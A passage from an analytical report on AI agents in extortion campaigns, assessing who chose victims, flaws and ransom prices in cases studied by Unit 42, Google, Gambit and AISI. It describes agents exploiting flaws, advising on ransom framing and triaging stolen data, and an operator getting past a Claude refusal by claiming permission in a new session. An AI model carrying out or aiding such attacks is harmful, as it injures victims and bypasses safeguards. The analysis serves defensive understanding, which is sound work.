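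Unit 42 argues that the agent failed only narrowly, since targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. This is plausible, because the agent sampled only about 0.4 percent of the Chinese n8n systems and could have continued through the list with little effort. But the session provides no evidence of what the agent would have done once inside a network, so Unit 42 overstates the result when it describes a working "end-to-end" capability.

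### How much the operator had decided

*An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), a summary by the University of Texas RSOC, a regional security center, says the operator sent one instruction over Telegram "and walked away". Unit 42 wrote more cautiously that it could not recover any input from the operator beyond the initial task, so the operator may have sent other messages.

Still, the agent probably chose n8n. In its notes, it gave reasons for leaving Langflow and for each step that followed, and an operator who wanted to attack n8n could have just named it. The choice of Langflow is less clear. Unit 42 credits the agent with identifying the flaw but does not say whether the initial task mentioned the product. The operator also had firm ideas about which flaws were worth looking for, having run a separate tool that collected news of serious flaws from 17 sources and used DeepSeek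 to pick out the exploitable ones.

It is also unclear who chose China. By limiting itself to Chinese systems, the agent ignored about 96 percent of the n8n systems on the list. Unit 42 writes that the agent attacked Chinese infrastructure "indiscriminately", which describes the lack of selection within China but doesn't explain why it attacked only Chinese systems. The limit may have come from the operator's task, the search procedure or the model. Many gangs spare their home country, so China was an odd choice for someone living there, and an unplanned default by the agent is at least possible.

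The operator was more selective when working by hand. One of the three Citrix victims was a government body in Malaysia. The operator attacked it over several days and later returned through a proxy to hide where the attack came from. Unit 42 saw more deliberate intent there than in the agent's campaigns.

### Google's patch-to-attack system

The second case comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on November 16, 2026. Google's researchers found a system called exploit_agent on a server left open to the internet. The system connected several AI models and used them to study popular web applications.

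Exploit_agent used software patches to find flaws it could attack. A patch is public, so anyone can compare the old code with the new, and the changed lines tend to show where the flaw was. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* likens this to a game of spot the difference. Exploit_agent continuously compared the old and new code, looked for changes that seemed to fix a security problem, drafted an exploit and ran it. It could then attack sites whose owners had not yet installed the patch.

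Google wrote that it had seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). As of September, Google had not yet observed attackers using fully autonomous pipelines against real targets.

The server also held data stolen from victims, along with scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing web shells (hidden programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely). Another script removed web shells that rival attackers had left.

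Google's published evidence does not show that any of the thefts ran entirely without people, though some reports combined these findings to say so. The Polish site GeekWeek wrote that the whole process, from finding the flaw to taking the data, was automatic. But as NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out, Google does not establish that an exploit written by the system led to any of the thefts. A person could have stolen the data with the other scripts, or before the system was running. A comment in the configuration file described exploit_agent as a "pilot", so it may have been new.

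An exploit may also fail when an agent runs it. After the programming language PHP received two patches in October 2026, hundreds of nonworking exploits appeared online, and Google suspects that language models wrote them. Testing exploits on real sites would at least show which ones fail, but Google has not published a success rate for exploit_agent or a number of victims.

Google also seems to regard the case as an early step. Journal de l'économie's *Un seuil important a été dépassé* reports that the company places current threats at stage five of seven. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months. The headline of Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) is therefore broader than the finding,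 which covers discovering and exploiting flaws but not everything that follows a break-in.

### Why the victims were French

Traces of victims on the server suggested to Google that the operator was particularly interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. Journal de l'économie instead reported in its headline that an AI abandoned by hackers was targeting French sites on its own. Google's reading is more convincing. Popular web applications are used all over the world, so a system that attacked every unpatched site it could find would hit victims in many countries. A cluster in one country and a few sectors suggests that somebody restricted the targets.

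It is not known how the operator might have done this. They could have supplied a list of sites, which would amount to naming organizations, or given the system a rule about country and sector. The French victims might also have come from earlier attacks by hand, in which case they would reflect the operator's interests but not how exploit_agent selected sites. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* notes that Google published neither a verified list of victims nor a total of successful intrusions, so outsiders cannot check how strong the French pattern is.

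The operator's identity would help explain the interest in France, but Google has not attributed the system to any group or state. The configuration file had comments in Russian, which Cybersecurity360 considers unreliable evidence of the operator's origin. Journal de l'économie reports that one comment was an instruction to the operator to put the AI models' access keys in the file rather than in the chat. That sounds like a coding assistant addressing its user, so a model may have written the comments. If so, the operator probably chatted with it in Russian.

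The purpose of the thefts is equally uncertain. Stolen data can be used for extortion or espionage, or sold. The script that removed rivals' web shells suggests that the operator wanted exclusive access to the compromised sites, which would make sense for any of these purposes.

### Who made which choice

The two campaigns look rather different once the four decisions are separated:

| Decision | Unit 42's case, in the agent's session | Google's exploit_agent |
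|---|---|---|
| Naming an organization | Apparently nobody, since the agent took systems from search results | Unknown |
| Naming a sector or country | China, chosen by either the operator or the agent, with no sector | Probably the operator, who favored French media, entertainment and education |
| Choosing a software flaw | The agent, at least in the switch to n8n | The system, among flaws that software makers had just patched |
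| Ranking victims already found | The agent, by software version and whether a form was open | Unknown |

In both cases, the AI's clearest choice was which flaw to exploit. That choice mattered a great deal in Unit 42's case, because switching from Langflow to n8n replaced one set of possible victims with a far larger one. Exploit_agent had less freedom because its operator had set it to compare patches, so software makers' release schedules largely determined which flaws it could consider next.

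The operators made their choices beforehand, mostly through the tools and settings they provided. The operator in the Unit 42 case gave the agent a way to search for exposed systems and count them, so the agent was likely to favor widely used products. A different tool, such as a database of company revenues, might have led it to different victims. Exploit_agent's operator decided that the system should hunt for patched flaws and run its exploits without asking. As far as is known, neither setup included a step where a person approved a target.

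The criteria were also technical. Unit 42's agent considered how many systems ran a product and how easily it could get in, but there is no sign that it considered who owned them. An extortionist also needs to know whether the owner can pay and would be harmed by a leak. GTG-2002's agent studied victims' finances, but only after it had their files. An attacker could combine the two methods by having one agent find vulnerable systems and another sort the victims by wealth after the theft.

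AI may already be helping attackers compile target lists in successful campaigns. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* describes attacks on PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. The attacks hit hundreds of organizations, starting four days after two flaws became public. The attacker probably used AI to build and test the exploits and to assemble the target list. It is not known whether a person removed any names from the list before the attacks began.

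## Setting, negotiating and collecting the ransom

After finding a victim and copying its files, an extortionist still has to agree on a price and collect the money. The evidence on GTG-2002 covers nothing after the ransom notes, and Sysdig reported no exchange between JadePuffer and a victim. In November 2026, Israeli television reported a case in which an agent also helped negotiate.

### The Israeli negotiation

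Gambit Security, the company that read the Aur0ra logs, investigated an attack on a large Israeli company that nobody has publicly named. Israel National News, relaying the Channel 12 broadcast, reported that Russian hackers had stolen about half a million files, including financial reports, bank details and personal information about senior executives. NEWSru.co.il's *Российский хакер поручил ИИ взломать сеть израильской компании и вести торг* (2026) describes a single hacker and dates the attack to a few weeks before the broadcast.

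The bargaining went as follows:

1. The attackers asked an AI agent to study the company's finances and estimate how much they could demand.
2. The agent estimated that the company could afford about $500,000, and helped draft a demand for that amount.
3. A company representative replied that his manager would not approve anything close to it. He cited experts who put the usual cost of such an attack at $60,000 to $80,000, and said he was willing to negotiate.
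4. The attackers gave this reply to the agent.
5. The agent took the reply as a sign that the company would bargain. It advised presenting the payment as "insurance" against the damage from a leak rather than as a penalty.

The public account ends there. Nobody has reported whether the attackers used the insurance argument, lowered their price or received any money.

Gambit does not appear to have published a written report on the case, so the details come from the broadcast and the outlets that relayed it. The steps listed by Israel National News and NEWSru.co.il suggest that the agent acted as an adviser. The attackers passed it the company's reply, and it answered with a recommendation, although Israel National News describes it as "actively involved in managing the extortion process" and, according to NEWSru.co.il's headline, the hacker assigned the bargaining to AI. The attackers probably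 sent the messages themselves, although neither outlet says so. If they did, a person had to choose each message before the talks could continue.

The agent had more influence over the price. In the GTG-2002 case, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the operator used the amounts the agent recommended. In this case, the demand matched the agent's estimate, so the agent in effect set the opening price, though the attackers could have changed it.

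It is harder to judge whether $500,000 was a good price. The company's figure was 12 to 16 percent of the demand, and well below the $150,000 median payment that Coveware reported for the second quarter of 2026. It looks like a low opening bid. The agent was right not to treat it as final, though this took little insight because the representative had said outright that he would negotiate.

The insurance advice was more skillful because the representative had blamed a manager who would refuse, and a manager can defend the cost of insurance more easily than a fine. But the comparison is poor, because an insurer compensates a customer when something goes wrong, while a company that pays for deletion cannot check that the files are gone.

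The agent had also estimated what the company could afford. Bank statements and financial reports help with that estimate, but the amount a company would pay depends on how much its managers fear a leak, and most victims of pure data theft pay nothing.

### Chatbots that answer victims directly

Gambit's researchers called this one of the first cases they had found in which AI helped prepare and conduct a ransom negotiation. More than a year earlier, in July 2025, Axios' *Ransomware gangs experiment with AI* reported that Global Group, a new ransomware service, was automating the conversation itself by sending victims to an AI chatbot. Picus Security had reviewed transcripts in which the chatbot demanded money and threatened to publish data.

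Victims reached the chatbot through a site on Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. They could upload an encrypted file to check that the group could decrypt it, while a timer counted down. Demands went as high as $1 million, according to IT Brew's *ransomware actors pitch automated chatbots* (2025). Affiliates could watch the conversations, set deadlines and step in from a phone.

Notebookcheck reported that the chatbot could handle several victims at once, around the clock, and needed a person only if a case escalated or became complicated. A ransomware service would also want potential affiliates to believe this. In the transcripts, the chatbot made demands and threats, but it is unclear whether it could agree to a lower price by itself.

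Global Group's chatbot sent the messages while affiliates supervised, whereas in the Israeli case the agent planned the approach and people apparently sent the messages. An action share based on messages sent would be high for the chatbot and close to zero for the agent, although the agent may have had more influence on the outcome.

### Using AI to find pressure points

AI can also strengthen an extortionist's position before bargaining begins. Uren describes FulcrumSec, a data extortion group active since about September 2025 that breaks in by simple means, such as exposed passwords and unpatched software. The group uses AI mainly to work out what it has stolen and to justify the ransom it demands.

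In June 2026, FulcrumSec told the site DataBreaches.net that it had taken 1.3 terabytes of data, about 700,000 files, from the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk. The group said a team of AI agents had analyzed the company's private drug-discovery models, and that the stolen data could save a competitor three to five years of work. It initially demanded $25 million. The group also called the company's security "absolutely catastrophic", which Uren interprets as an attempt to raise the prospect of lawsuits.

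These statements were part of the extortion, and a group asking for $25 million has a strong incentive to exaggerate the value of the files and the sophistication of its analysis. The finished analysis is easier to verify because FulcrumSec gives journalists and researchers detailed AI-written reports on its victims. After breaking into the technology company Avnet in October 2025, it supplied a full file list, a description of the contents and an explanation of its logo. It claimed to have charged the AI summary to an OpenAI key stolen from Avnet.

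Uren also cites the security firm GuidePoint, which believes that the ransomware group DragonForce uses language models to make its threats more plausible. DragonForce has told victims that it employs lawyers, implying that it understands their legal exposure and duty to report a breach. Both groups have actually stolen data and sometimes been paid, so they are at least using AI in a working extortion business.

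### TITAN's pricing tool and The Gentlemen's plans

A group called TITAN claims that its AI tool calculates the highest ransom a victim can definitely pay. Самусенко (2026) reports the claim in *ИИ-вымогатели*, an article in the Russian government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, citing the security company Positive Technologies. TITAN says the tool first sorts stolen documents by confidentiality, finds the files that would most damage the victim's reputation and looks for signs of tax evasion. It also says the tool runs on the group's own servers and processes up to 700 gigabytes in under an hour.

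This claim is advertising by criminals, relayed by Positive Technologies, and nobody has reported testing the tool or seeing a ransom it calculated. Ransomware groups compete for affiliates, and a tool advertised as securing the largest possible payment is a good selling point. It may also intimidate victims. Positive Technologies also has a commercial interest, since it recommends its own data-classification product in the same article.

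The speed is believable for some kinds of sorting but not for close reading. Processing 700 gigabytes in an hour requires reading about 194 megabytes per second, which an ordinary solid-state drive can do. A program could classify files by name, type and keywords at that rate. But if even 1 percent of the data were plain text, a language model would have to read nearly half a million tokens (word fragments) per second. That would probably take at least a dozen high-end AI chips. TITAN's tool more likely filters the files first and gives a model only a small selection.

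The claim about the highest payable ransom is even weaker. Stolen accounts may show a company's cash and perhaps its insurance cover, but not what its managers will decide. The tool could estimate an upper limit, as the agent did in the Israeli case, but the group would still have to bargain to find out how much the victim would pay.

Members of The Gentlemen also discussed using their own AI models to process stolen data and find the files that would put the most pressure on victims. Samusenko says they were considering this, while IT Pro reported that the group already uses AI for data triage and negotiations. The leaked discussions are better evidence than an advertisement, because the members were not trying to impress outsiders. But the discussions do not show that anyone carried out the plan.

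More direct evidence comes from one suspected affiliate. In Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026), Gambit describes an operator who used Claude Code during intrusions into six organizations in June 2026. Gambit links the operator to The Gentlemen with medium confidence. The operator asked which of one victim's databases were most important, and Claude ranked them, singling out the live production system and a store of client documents. At the operator's request, Claude then prepared copies of two databases, and the operator took one.

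In that case, data triage happened before the theft and determined what the operator stole, but the operator asked the question and requested the copies. Gambit's findings, as Help Net Security reports them, do not show Claude setting a ransom.

The same case suggests why groups might want their own models. During another intrusion, Claude refused to continue because the operator had no confirmed authorization, so the operator had to start a new session and claim to have permission. A privately run model could avoid such refusals, and Samusenko reports that using one also reduces the risk of bans and leaks. If more groups switch, companies like Anthropic will see less of how criminals choose files and set prices.

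### Attackers who were too busy to be paid

In late November 2026, Reuters reported that a US company had tried to pay a ransomware gang, which replied that it was "too busy currently" and would return when it had capacity. The Business Times reprinted the report as *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*.

The story comes from Guy Segal, head of the Israeli incident-response company Sygnia. Sygnia had turned away several victims on October 29, apparently including this one, so he may have heard about the reply secondhand. Reuters does not name the gang or say whether it used AI.

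If the story is accurate, the most natural explanation is that the gang really was short of time. The victim had already agreed to pay, which fewer than one in four do, so the gang had less reason to delay as a tactic than it would with a victim who was still resisting. It may also have been unready to deliver what it had promised, perhaps because it could not find the right decryption key. Either way, it had evidently not set up an agent that could take the payment and finish the deal.

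The remaining work may have been small. Someone had to provide a payment address, confirm that the money had arrived and send whatever the gang had promised. A gang might keep these tasks for a trusted member, since a mistake could lose the whole ransom. Several extortions could then have to wait for that one person, however many networks the gang's agents had entered.

The reply came during what security companies call "Black October". LB.ua's *Компанії з кібербезпеки відмовляють жертвам хакерів через різке зростання ШІ-атак* (2026), published on November 30, summarizes a Reuters survey of 16 technology, insurance and incident-response companies. Most reported a sharp rise in breaches in October, often of 30 to 100 percent. Experts told Reuters that freely available agents had made hackers much more effective.

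Other companies reported smaller changes. Rapid7 counted 41 percent more incidents than a year earlier, but the number of severe incidents stayed level. Sophos and Huntress reported no increase in incidents, although Sophos' billable hours rose by 23 percent. Serious extortion cases therefore may not rise as fast as break-ins.

The shortage of people also affects victims. Sygnia turned away as many companies on October 29 as it had from January to June. Coalition's negotiators cut opening demands by an average of 65 percent in 2025. Victims without professional help may bargain badly, so attackers may collect more from each victim they have time to deal with.

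The cost of running agents is unlikely to limit these gangs. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes a card-theft campaign that cost an average of about $25 per target, according to the operator's own accounts. At that price, one ransom at Coveware's median of $150,000 would pay for attacks on 6,000 companies. Intrusions into large corporate networks may cost much more, but even at a hundred times the price, the same ransom would pay for 60.

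### n0n's claim of 365 victims

A little-known group called n0n would face the same problem on a larger scale if its reported victim count is right. According to National Law Review, the group uses AI agents to attack victims and to develop and maintain its tools, and recorded 365 victims in three months. The article gives no source for that number, which may come from the leak site where n0n announces its attacks.

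In November 2026, n0n claimed to have stolen data from two major credit card companies and a large bank, and gave them 48 hours to respond. n0n published some of the data on November 19. The bank denied that it was a victim, blamed an outage the previous week on a software bug and said there was no evidence of a cyberattack. One of the card companies confirmed only that no payment card data had been compromised, which does not rule out the theft of other records.

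A group can easily add a false name to a leak site, and might claim responsibility for an outage it read about in the news. A bank also has reasons to play down a breach. But if the bank is right, n0n invented at least one of its most prominent victims, and the total of 365 deserves less trust.

The total would also be remarkable for a new group. The groups that Check Point tracks listed a combined 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, and 365 would be about 13 percent of that, although the periods only partly overlap. ZeroFox had predicted that the next known agentic ransomware campaign would probably come from an unknown or little-known group, and n0n fits that description. ZeroFox also expected such groups' agents to produce "operationally broken extortion demands". The length of n0n's victim list does not show whether its demands worked.

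The human-run gang Black Basta spent up to two weeks on negotiations and based its prices on the victim's size, according to leaked chats reported by CyberScoop. It attacked 520 victims before it shut down in 2025 and collected at least $107 million, an average of about $206,000 per victim, including those who paid nothing.

At 365 victims in three months, n0n would be adding about four a day. If every victim replied and each negotiation took two weeks, the group would have about 56 running at once. A strict 48-hour deadline would cut that to about eight, which a small team could handle. In practice many victims never respond, which would lower both numbers. Nothing published shows who or what answers n0n's victims.

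Uren reports that the INC and Lynx groups, which researchers have linked to an AI-driven campaign to steal logins, use AI to hack more often and make up for falling payment rates. This gives them more victims to deal with. FulcrumSec instead tries to earn more from each victim, and its AI-written reports save work on cases it would have to argue anyway. Earning more from each victim makes more sense for a gang that already has more victims than it can answer.

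### Collecting and laundering the money

No published account of these cases shows an AI agent receiving a ransom, laundering it or turning it into cash for an extortion group. This is only weak evidence that people still do all of this work, because investigators have mostly worked from victims' networks, exposed servers and records of AI sessions, and a gang may handle its money on other machines or through a separate launderer.

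An agent can write a payment address into a ransom note, but someone must control the wallet behind it. JadePuffer probably could not have collected a payment, because the Bitcoin address in its note seems to have belonged to a stranger. Global Group's chatbot could ask for money, but the reports on it do not describe what happened after a victim paid.

A gang has to divide the ransoms it collects. At Black Basta, internal performance assessments strongly influenced wages and each team's share of the ransoms, according to CyberScoop. An operator who uses agents instead of affiliates has fewer people to pay and less to argue about. The money still has to pass through wallets and exchanges before anyone can spend it safely, and a lone operator may have no one to launder it.

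Inexperienced attackers can have trouble getting paid. Uren contrasts the lone hackers who struggled to profit from their AI-assisted break-ins with established groups such as FulcrumSec and DragonForce, which already knew how to bargain with victims and collect payment.

Some criminals avoid negotiation by stealing credit card data, which they can profit from without the victim's agreement, so nobody has to set a ransom or answer emails. In a campaign Sela describes, agents attacked online retailers with little supervision. The attackers took at least 600,000 unexpired credit card records from two companies and placed card-stealing code on five companies' websites. The operator typed only a few prompts per target, some of them about this code, including one asking whether it was inconspicuous enough.

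Hackers who steal cryptocurrency directly don't have to negotiate a ransom. On October 29, the day Sygnia was turning victims away, thieves took $6 billion from the exchange Binance, but they still had to launder the money.

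## Which functions stayed with people, and whether agents could do them

In five of the cases, an AI agent took part, or probably took part, in an extortion attempt: GTG-2002's campaign, JadePuffer, the Aur0ra intrusions, the 3AM attack on UK schools and the theft from the Israeli company. The table shows who did most of the work in each of the nine functions of an extortion operation. "Agent" includes work the agent carried out at a person's request. "Shared" means people and the agent each did a substantial part, and "unknown" means the published evidence is inconclusive.

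| Function | GTG-2002 | JadePuffer | Aur0ra | 3AM | Israeli company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing infrastructure | Shared | Human | Shared | Unknown | Unknown |
| Choosing victims | Shared | Human | Human | Unknown | Unknown |
| Initial access | Unknown | Shared | Human | Unknown | Unknown |
| Lateral movement and credential theft | Agent | Agent | Shared | Shared | Unknown |
| Data triage | Agent | Agent | Unknown | Unknown | Agent |
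| Setting the price | Agent | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Agent |
| Writing the demand | Agent | Agent | Unknown | Unknown | Shared |
| Negotiating | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Shared |
| Collecting and laundering payment | Unknown | Unknown | Human | Unknown | Unknown |

Some of these entries are judgment calls. JadePuffer's initial access counts as shared because the agent broke into the first server but a person probably supplied the database password. Claude worked out the ransoms in the GTG-2002 case, though the operator may have changed the figures. Aur0ra's demand is hard to classify as "human" or "agent" because the group used a standard note, and nobody has said who wrote the original. CloudSEK found the note built into the encryption program, identical to the one the group had published.

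### Where the agents worked

All nine "agent" entries lie between lateral movement and writing the demand. Four of the five "human" entries are in the first three rows, and the fifth is for Aur0ra's payments.

Part of the explanation is that somebody has to set up an agent and give it a goal, so a person will nearly always have some role before the intrusion starts. The middle functions also suit a language model because it can do them by reading files and writing text or commands. Inside a network, the output usually shows within seconds whether a command has worked.

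Operators do not seem to hand over the junior jobs first. In The Gentlemen, the administrator manages negotiations, while affiliates and brokers get into networks. Yet GTG-2002's operator and the attackers of the Israeli company asked an agent to work out how much to demand, and Aur0ra's members did the break-ins themselves. That request carries little risk because the operator can quickly read the figure and change it.

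A person chose the victims in the JadePuffer and Aur0ra cases, but that is not a general rule. The agent in Unit 42's case and Google's exploit_agent both chose which software flaws to attack. The table leaves out these two cases because no ransom demand is known in either.

Of the 45 entries, 23 are "unknown". Eight of those 23 are from the 3AM case. Eight of the ten entries for negotiation and payment are unknown.

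### Aur0ra's payments

Aur0ra is the only one of the five cases in which investigators traced the money. CloudSEK recovered a key from the encryption program and used it to access the record of a finished negotiation. The talks began with a demand and a deadline for publishing the data, and ended in a settlement. Once the victim had committed to paying, the operator discouraged any further contact.

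The wallet address the operator gave the victim held 7 bitcoin when CloudSEK examined it. The company thinks the money more likely came from several extortions than from a single payment. Working with the blockchain-analysis firm TRM Labs, it identified two confirmed payments by victims and two more that probably came from other victims. Most of the traced money passed through two large collection points before the group cashed it out. One payment instead went through a "peeling chain", in which the launderer splits off a little money at each of many transfers.

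The two sides of the group divided these payments in varying ratios (35/65, 21/79, 46/54 and 40/60), whereas The Gentlemen's administrator always keeps 10 percent. Human sources also told CloudSEK directly that affiliates negotiate their share for each victim, depending on the size of the ransom and other factors. The function is marked as human mainly because people apparently bargained with each other over the proceeds. They would still have needed to agree even if an agent had worked for one of them.

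The evidence is weaker for the other parts of the job. A blockchain records that money moved from one address to another, but not whether a person or a program sent it. Similarly, an AI model could have drafted some of the messages the victim received without leaving any trace in the negotiation record. A person probably conducted those talks, but the table lists this as "unknown" because the record would look much the same if an AI model had.

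### What each kind of observer can see

The pattern in the table partly reflects who investigated each case. A model provider can see an operator's prompts and the agent's actions, but not the operator's email or wallets. The GTG-2002 column is consistent with this, with four "agent" entries in the middle and nothing on negotiation or payment. A provider also sees only the use of its own models, so it would miss any work that an operator gave to another company's models.

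Outsiders may also be unable to check a provider's account. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) notes that independent researchers disputed Anthropic's report on the 2025 espionage campaign because it included no technical traces they could look for in their own records. The digest contrasts this with the breach of nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, for which investigators recovered a forensic record.

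A security company on the victim's side sees the commands that arrive but not the prompts behind them, which is why the 3AM column is almost empty. Sysdig could fill in more of JadePuffer's column because the attacker's code contained comments explaining each step. But the two "human" entries in that column depend on what Clark later told reporters, including those at ITPro, rather than on the captured code.

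Victim-side investigators can also miss an agent. Bitdefender called the 3AM attack the first of its kind it had documented in Europe, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (2026). Much of the evidence was in the delays between commands, so investigators could easily have mistaken any earlier attacks of the same kind for human work.

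An exposed server can hold the prompts and the results, but it may also hold the agent's claims about what it achieved, which are less reliable. When Gambit used the operator's server to reconstruct the card-theft campaign against online retailers, Sela separated three kinds of evidence: stolen data and tools on the server, compromises that the researchers confirmed on victims' websites, and logs that included the AI's claims.

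In the Aur0ra logs, the agent found a vulnerable machine at a German manufacturer, recommended an attack and rated its chance of success "VERY HIGH", according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Tel Aviv-based firm helps uncover Russian-speaking hackers’ use of SpaceX’s AI tool*. The rating was only a prediction, and Reuters could not tell from the chats how much the agent had contributed.

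Only careless operators leave servers like this exposed, and they may also supervise their agents loosely. In Unit 42's case, the agent itself had put the operator's home directory online. If such operators are overrepresented in the published cases, those cases make agents look more independent than they usually are.

The source of the evidence is less clear in the Israeli case, because Israel National News' *How Russian hackers tried to extort $500,000 from an Israeli company* does not explain how Gambit obtained its information. The account includes the attackers' questions to the agent and the agent's advice, which the victim would not have seen, so Gambit presumably had access to something on the attackers' side. That would explain why this column has entries for price and negotiation where others have none.

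An "unknown" entry is therefore not evidence that a person did the work. If GTG-2002's operator had used another company's model to answer victims and a script to move the money, Anthropic would have seen the same sessions and could have published the same report. A person is still the best guess for most of the unknown entries on negotiation and payment, but that guess is based almost entirely on how human gangs have always worked and on the many AI-assisted hackers who failed to make money, rather than on evidence from these cases.

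### Why a human entry does not show that an agent would fail

Even where a person clearly did a job, an agent might have been able to do it. For instance, Aur0ra's members started the encryption themselves, but perhaps only because they distrusted the agent.

Operators would have reason to distrust the agent. In one of the card-theft intrusions, its cleanup routine destroyed the victim's data, and Sela found instructions in the operator's playbook that could cause the same damage elsewhere. An operator might keep doing a task that the agent would usually do well because a rare mistake could be serious.

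It is hard to tell from real cases whether an agent could have performed the functions that stayed with people, because the operator decides what the agent gets to try. Researchers can test this by removing the operator and measuring how far the agent gets, and they have done so for some of the nine functions.

### Ransomware 3.0

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype, built at New York University, that runs on a victim's computer with no human operator. The prototype is linked to a sample that the security company ESET first reported as PromptLock. The researchers kept their experiments in a closed environment and released no usable ransomware.

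Ordinary ransomware contains finished malicious code. The prototype instead contains instructions in plain language, which it sends to a language model. The model writes code, the program runs it, and the model then checks the result and suggests corrections if something failed. The work proceeds in four stages:

1. Reconnaissance: identify the type of computer and list the user's files.
2. Leverage: pick out sensitive files and read or summarize them.
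3. Launch: choose whether to steal, encrypt or destroy the files, then do it.
4. Notification: write a ransom note that refers to the victim's own data.

The researchers tried this on a personal computer, a company server and a small industrial controller. For each, they prepared ten sets of 200 to 500 files, including ten sensitive ones per set. They used two open-weight models from OpenAI, which anyone can download and run, one with 120 billion parameters and the other with 20 billion.

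Both models found about 98 percent of all the files. They were less good at recognizing the sensitive ones:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive files identified, personal computer | 78% | 83% |
| Sensitive files identified, company server | 72% | 78% |
| Sensitive files identified, industrial controller | 38% | 48% |
| Chosen files successfully stolen, encrypted or destroyed, all machines | 90% | 96% |

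The controller was harder because its important files were often technical settings, which are not obviously private. Tax returns are easy to recognize by file name, but the importance of a configuration file may depend on what the machine does.

The paper's results for this step are not entirely consistent. It also reports that the larger model succeeded in 90 to 100 percent of runs and defines success as finding all ten sensitive files, which cannot be right if the model found fewer than half of them on the controller. The file-by-file figures are more detailed and probably more reliable.

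The larger model was more accurate but refused more often. It extracted the contents of the sensitive files in only 10 to 40 percent of runs, depending on the machine, mostly because it declined to open private data. The smaller model extracted them in 90 to 100 percent of runs. A refusal did not stop the attack. In one closely monitored run, the larger model refused to read the files but still encrypted nine of the ten sensitive ones, and the only effect of the refusal was that the ransom note lacked personal details.

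The smaller model often made mistakes in the encryption. In eight runs where its encryption appeared to work, it followed the intended method correctly only once. Raz and colleagues think an attacker could usually adjust the decryption tool to compensate, but in rare cases the files might be unrecoverable. JadePuffer's victim faced a similar problem because the agent had not saved the key.

A complete run used about 23,000 tokens and would have cost about $0.70 at OpenAI's prices for GPT-5. With an open-weight model on the attacker's own hardware, it would cost almost nothing. Raz and colleagues argue that this could make smaller victims worth attacking. The low cost may make the intrusion worthwhile, but their estimate leaves out the time spent answering victims and collecting payment.

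The experiment mainly tests data triage, theft or encryption, and writing the demand. The researchers assumed the attacker already had a foothold, and left out lateral movement, gaining higher privileges, evading security software, negotiation and payment. They also supplied any Bitcoin address the note needed, so the model could not make JadePuffer's apparent mistake of inventing one.

The phrase "no human operator" also needs qualification, because the researchers had fixed the four stages and written the instructions for each, much as an operator does in an instruction file. The model chose from three types of attack, and the researchers counted its choices as correct if it stole from the personal computer, encrypted the server and destroyed the controller's files. Destroying files may suit a saboteur, but an extortionist without a copy would have nothing to sell back. The test therefore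 shows that a model could follow a criminal plan without supervision in August 2025, but it gives little evidence of whether a model could devise a profitable one.

### Simulated corporate networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether agents can move through a network, a function that Ransomware 3.0 omits. Its main test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections. An agent has to complete 32 steps in sequence to take over the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

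In results from May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts. Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures are best read as a minimum for what agents can now do.

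Agents do much better when they can use more computing. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each time the computing budget grew by a given factor, performance improved by roughly the same amount, with no sign of leveling off. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for each attempt and expects that recent models would do better with more, so an agent that fails may just have run out of budget.

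AISI's shorter tests help explain why Aur0ra's operator had to step in. They estimate the longest task a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in Gambit's Aur0ra logs, that was 16 minutes. With the same token limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. The comparison is rough because there were only six of these tasks and AISI had limited data on how long people take to do them. Still, a newer model could probably have done without much of the help that Aur0ra's operator gave the agent.

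Criminals may not have reliable access to the strongest models, because developers can ban them, but they can run open-weight models privately. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best of these, GLM-5.2, got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. On average, GLM-5.2 matched the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 of 32 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

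A full attempt cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, which did not get as far. Even $85 is a small fraction of the cost of 20 hours of an expert's time.

These tests measure lateral movement and credential theft under easy conditions. The agent starts with access to the network, which contains deliberate weaknesses. No defenders watch the network, and no security products try to block the agent. Aur0ra's operator had to tell the agent to use quieter methods. AISI's simulation doesn't penalize agents for setting off alarms, so the results cannot show whether newer models still need that kind of correction. AISI plans to add active defenses to future tests.

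A simulated company also has no customers, reputation or money, so an agent can finish all 32 steps without having to work out which files would embarrass the managers or how much they might pay to keep those files private.

### Language models as bargainers

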